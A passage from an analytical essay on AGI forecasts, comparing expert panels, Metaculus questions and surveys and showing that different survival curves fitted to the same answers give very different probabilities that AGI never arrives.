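| Panel A, third expert | 30% | 2050 | 15% |
| Panel B, first expert | 95% | 2050 | 48% |
| Panel B, second expert | 80% | 2035 | 64% |
| Panel B, third expert | 30% | 2070 | 6% |

The median probability of AGI by 2050 is 16% in Panel A and 48% in Panel B. The median would be exactly 40% if experts who think AGI more likely also always expected it sooner, because the same expert would then be the median on both steps. That pattern is plausible for a real panel, so 40% is a reasonable estimate, but only the individual answers could confirm it.

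The other 20% is the probability of "not before 2100", which includes both AGI in the 22nd century and no AGI ever. It also includes a future in which AGI exists but fewer than half of the panelists agree that it does, for instance because their standards have risen along with the technology.

The panel's figures hardly constrain how this 20% divides between AGI after 2100 and AGI never. They imply a hazard of about 1.7% a year until 2039, 2.6% until 2050, 2.7% until 2065 and 2.0% from then until 2100. If the hazard stays at 2.0% after 2100, the probability of AGI reaches 97% by 2200 and π is zero. If it halves every 20 years instead, π is 11%. If AGI is built either by 2100 or never, π is the full 20%.

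In an earlier report, the institute presented an average forecast of 23% as the probability of a rapid-progress scenario. It had actually asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled that scenario. The institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed this out, according to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a post that presents the panel. The AGI question does yield a probability, but the event being forecast is agreement among the panelists themselves.

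### Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts, has two long-running questions about AGI that define it differently. The easier one requires a single system that passes a text-based Turing test, does well on a language-understanding test and the math section of an American university entrance exam, and learns to play an old video game. The harder one requires a system that passes a longer Turing test with expert questioners, has broad knowledge and programming skill, and can assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Neither definition includes a cost condition, unlike those of AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute.

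Forecasters assign probability to dates up to a final date and may leave some probability beyond it. The combined median is unconditional, unlike the panel's 2050. But the probability beyond the final date includes both late arrival and no arrival, as the panel's 20% does. If a forecaster leaves 8% beyond that date, π can be anything from zero to 8%.

The scoring may also discourage forecasters from putting probability on no arrival. A forecaster who correctly predicts an early arrival receives the score as soon as it happens, but one who correctly predicts no arrival has to wait until the last date, by which time they may have left the site or died.

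The AI Futures Project forecasts milestones other than AGI. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes an Automated Coder, which fully automates coding, and superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a more concrete definition of the first, under which an AI is an Automated Coder if the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

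The published changes to these forecasts concern timing. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor did, and the August 2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier. The references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) list another update from November 2026, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

In a model that projects progress from growing inputs, π comes from the projections in which progress permanently stops short of the milestone. If the projections end in a fixed year, any that has not reached the milestone by then is censored, and the forecaster must decide whether to count it as late or never.

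### When some experts say AGI already exists

For most events in survival analysis, people agree on whether the event has happened, but the status of the one available record for AGI is disputed. OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might mark the beginning of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, which cites a Bloomberg article.

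Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when AGI would be achieved. It defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks its developers did not train it to do. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% of respondents think AGI already exists, 24.3% expect it within two years and 19.4% expect it in three to five years. Four people (3.9%) think it cannot be achieved. The remaining 30% gave a longer time or no date.

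This is one of the few surveys with an answer for never, but 3.9% is the share of respondents who chose it, which can differ from the average probability they give to never. Someone who puts 40% on never and spreads the other 60% over a range of dates would probably choose a date. If the four who chose never are certain of it and the other 99 each put 10% on it, the average probability is 13.5%. The answer "cannot be achieved" also covers only impossibility, so a researcher who expects a permanent ban would have had to choose another answer.

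The 23 people who say that AGI exists must put π at zero under the Cybernews definition, but they could give it a high value under another without contradicting themselves. AI may already match a well-educated person at a wide range of intellectual tasks and still never do every physical job more cheaply than a human worker. A machine that could do everything, but always at three times the cost of human labour, would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's price condition but not that of AI Impacts. The value of π therefore depends on the definition of AGI, and averaging forecasts that use different definitions combines probabilities of different events.

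### Four curves for the same three answers

If forecasters don't directly give the probability of never, π, an analyst might try to infer it from the shape of the curve. Whatever curve the analyst fits, π cannot exceed 1 − p, where p is the forecaster's probability that the event happens by some date. The last date gives the tightest limit. The table applies this limit to median answers from the surveys.

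| Source | Last median answer | Largest possible π |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2023, tasks, dates for given probabilities | 90% after 50 years | 10% |
| AI Impacts 2023, tasks, probabilities for given dates | 50% after 40 years | 50% |
| AI Impacts 2023, occupations, probabilities for given dates | 10% after 50 years | 90% |
| Forecasting Research Institute 2026 | 80% before 2100 | 20% |

The lower limit is zero in every row. We can use the second row to see what a fitted curve adds. Its median answers were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. These are medians of separate answers, but we can treat them as one person's beliefs and fit four curves to them.

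The first is a gamma distribution fitted by least squares, as in Grace and colleagues. Its shape parameter is about 1.3 and its scale about 40 years, so its hazard rises towards 2.5% a year. It gives 13%, 27% and 51% at the three dates, a close but not exact fit.

The second is a mixture cure model with a Weibull latency:

P(T ≤ t) = (1 − π)[1 − exp(−(t/s)^k)].

Dividing each answer by 1 − π gives the probability conditional on the event ever happening. The cumulative hazard for those cases is (t/s)^k, so it grows by a factor of 2^k whenever t doubles. With π = 0, the cumulative hazards from the three answers are 0.105, 0.357 and 0.693, which grow by factors of 3.4 and 1.9. With π = 0.485, they are 0.216, 0.873 and 3.53, and both factors are 4.05. The two factors are equal only at this value of π, where the model fits all three answers exactly with k = 2.02 and s = 21.4 years.

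The third is a mixture with a lognormal latency, which we can solve by hand. The dates 10, 20 and 40 are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so the normal quantiles of the three probabilities, after division by 1 − π, must also be evenly spaced. With π = 0.4 the probabilities become 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, which meet this condition exactly because 1/6 and 5/6 are symmetric about 1/2. The median waiting time, given that the event happens, is 20 years.

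The fourth is the Burr distribution:

S(t) = (1 + (t/s)^c)^(−k).

In the gamma frailty model with a Weibull baseline, nobody has zero risk, so π is zero. The model also fits all three points exactly, with c = 3.12, k = 0.164 and s = 10.3 years. Its hazard is approximately 0.51/t at large t.

| Curve | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 80 | Year 160 | π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 13% | 27% | 51% | 80% | 97% | 0% |
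| Weibull mixture | 10% | 30% | 50% | 52% | 52% | 48% |
| Lognormal mixture | 10% | 30% | 50% | 58% | 60% | 40% |
| Burr | 10% | 30% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 0% |

The last three curves are identical at every date the respondent gave an answer for, so no measure of fit can distinguish them. By year 80 they differ by 13 percentage points, and their values of π cover almost the whole range that the answers allow. Under the Burr curve, the event is certain to happen eventually but has a 10% chance of not having happened after 1,000 years. The fitted gamma curve, which is closest to the method behind the survey's published dates, is far above the other three from year 80 onwards.

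The estimate also changes with the form of the question. Among respondents who gave dates, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Fitting the Weibull mixture to these answers gives a π of about 2% instead of 48%. A Burr curve also passes through all three, again with π at zero. No lognormal mixture passes through them, which is consistent with Adamczewski's remark that he knows of no three-parameter family that can match every possible set of three answers.

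AI Impacts assigned respondents to the two forms at random, so the groups should have similar beliefs about whether AGI will ever arrive. But an analyst who inferred π with the Weibull mixture would conclude that one group thinks AGI has about even odds of never arriving and the other thinks this is very unlikely.

### Asking for never directly

Asking for a fourth or fifth date would not determine π. If the person with the three answers added 58% by year 80, the lognormal mixture would fit and the other two exact curves would not. But a more flexible proper distribution could match all four answers, and π could still be anything from zero to 42%. Later dates lower this upper limit only by as much as the forecaster's probability rises.

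Adding one question to the institute's two-step format, the probability that AGI will ever exist, would fix this. If a panelist answers 80% for "before 2100" and 90% for "ever", they give a 10% probability to a later arrival and a 10% probability to never, which is π. Their conditional dates then supply the part of the latency distribution up to 2100, and only the timing of later arrivals remains unknown.

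The answer would still depend on wording. A forecaster needs to know whether a machine that is possible but banned counts, whether the price matters, and who decides that the event has happened. Two forms of one question in the survey produced 50% dates 17 and 34 years away, so forecasters may well give different values of π when asked for the probability of "never" than when asked for the probability of "ever". Asking half of a panel each question would measure this effect, which a curve fitted to dates would hide.
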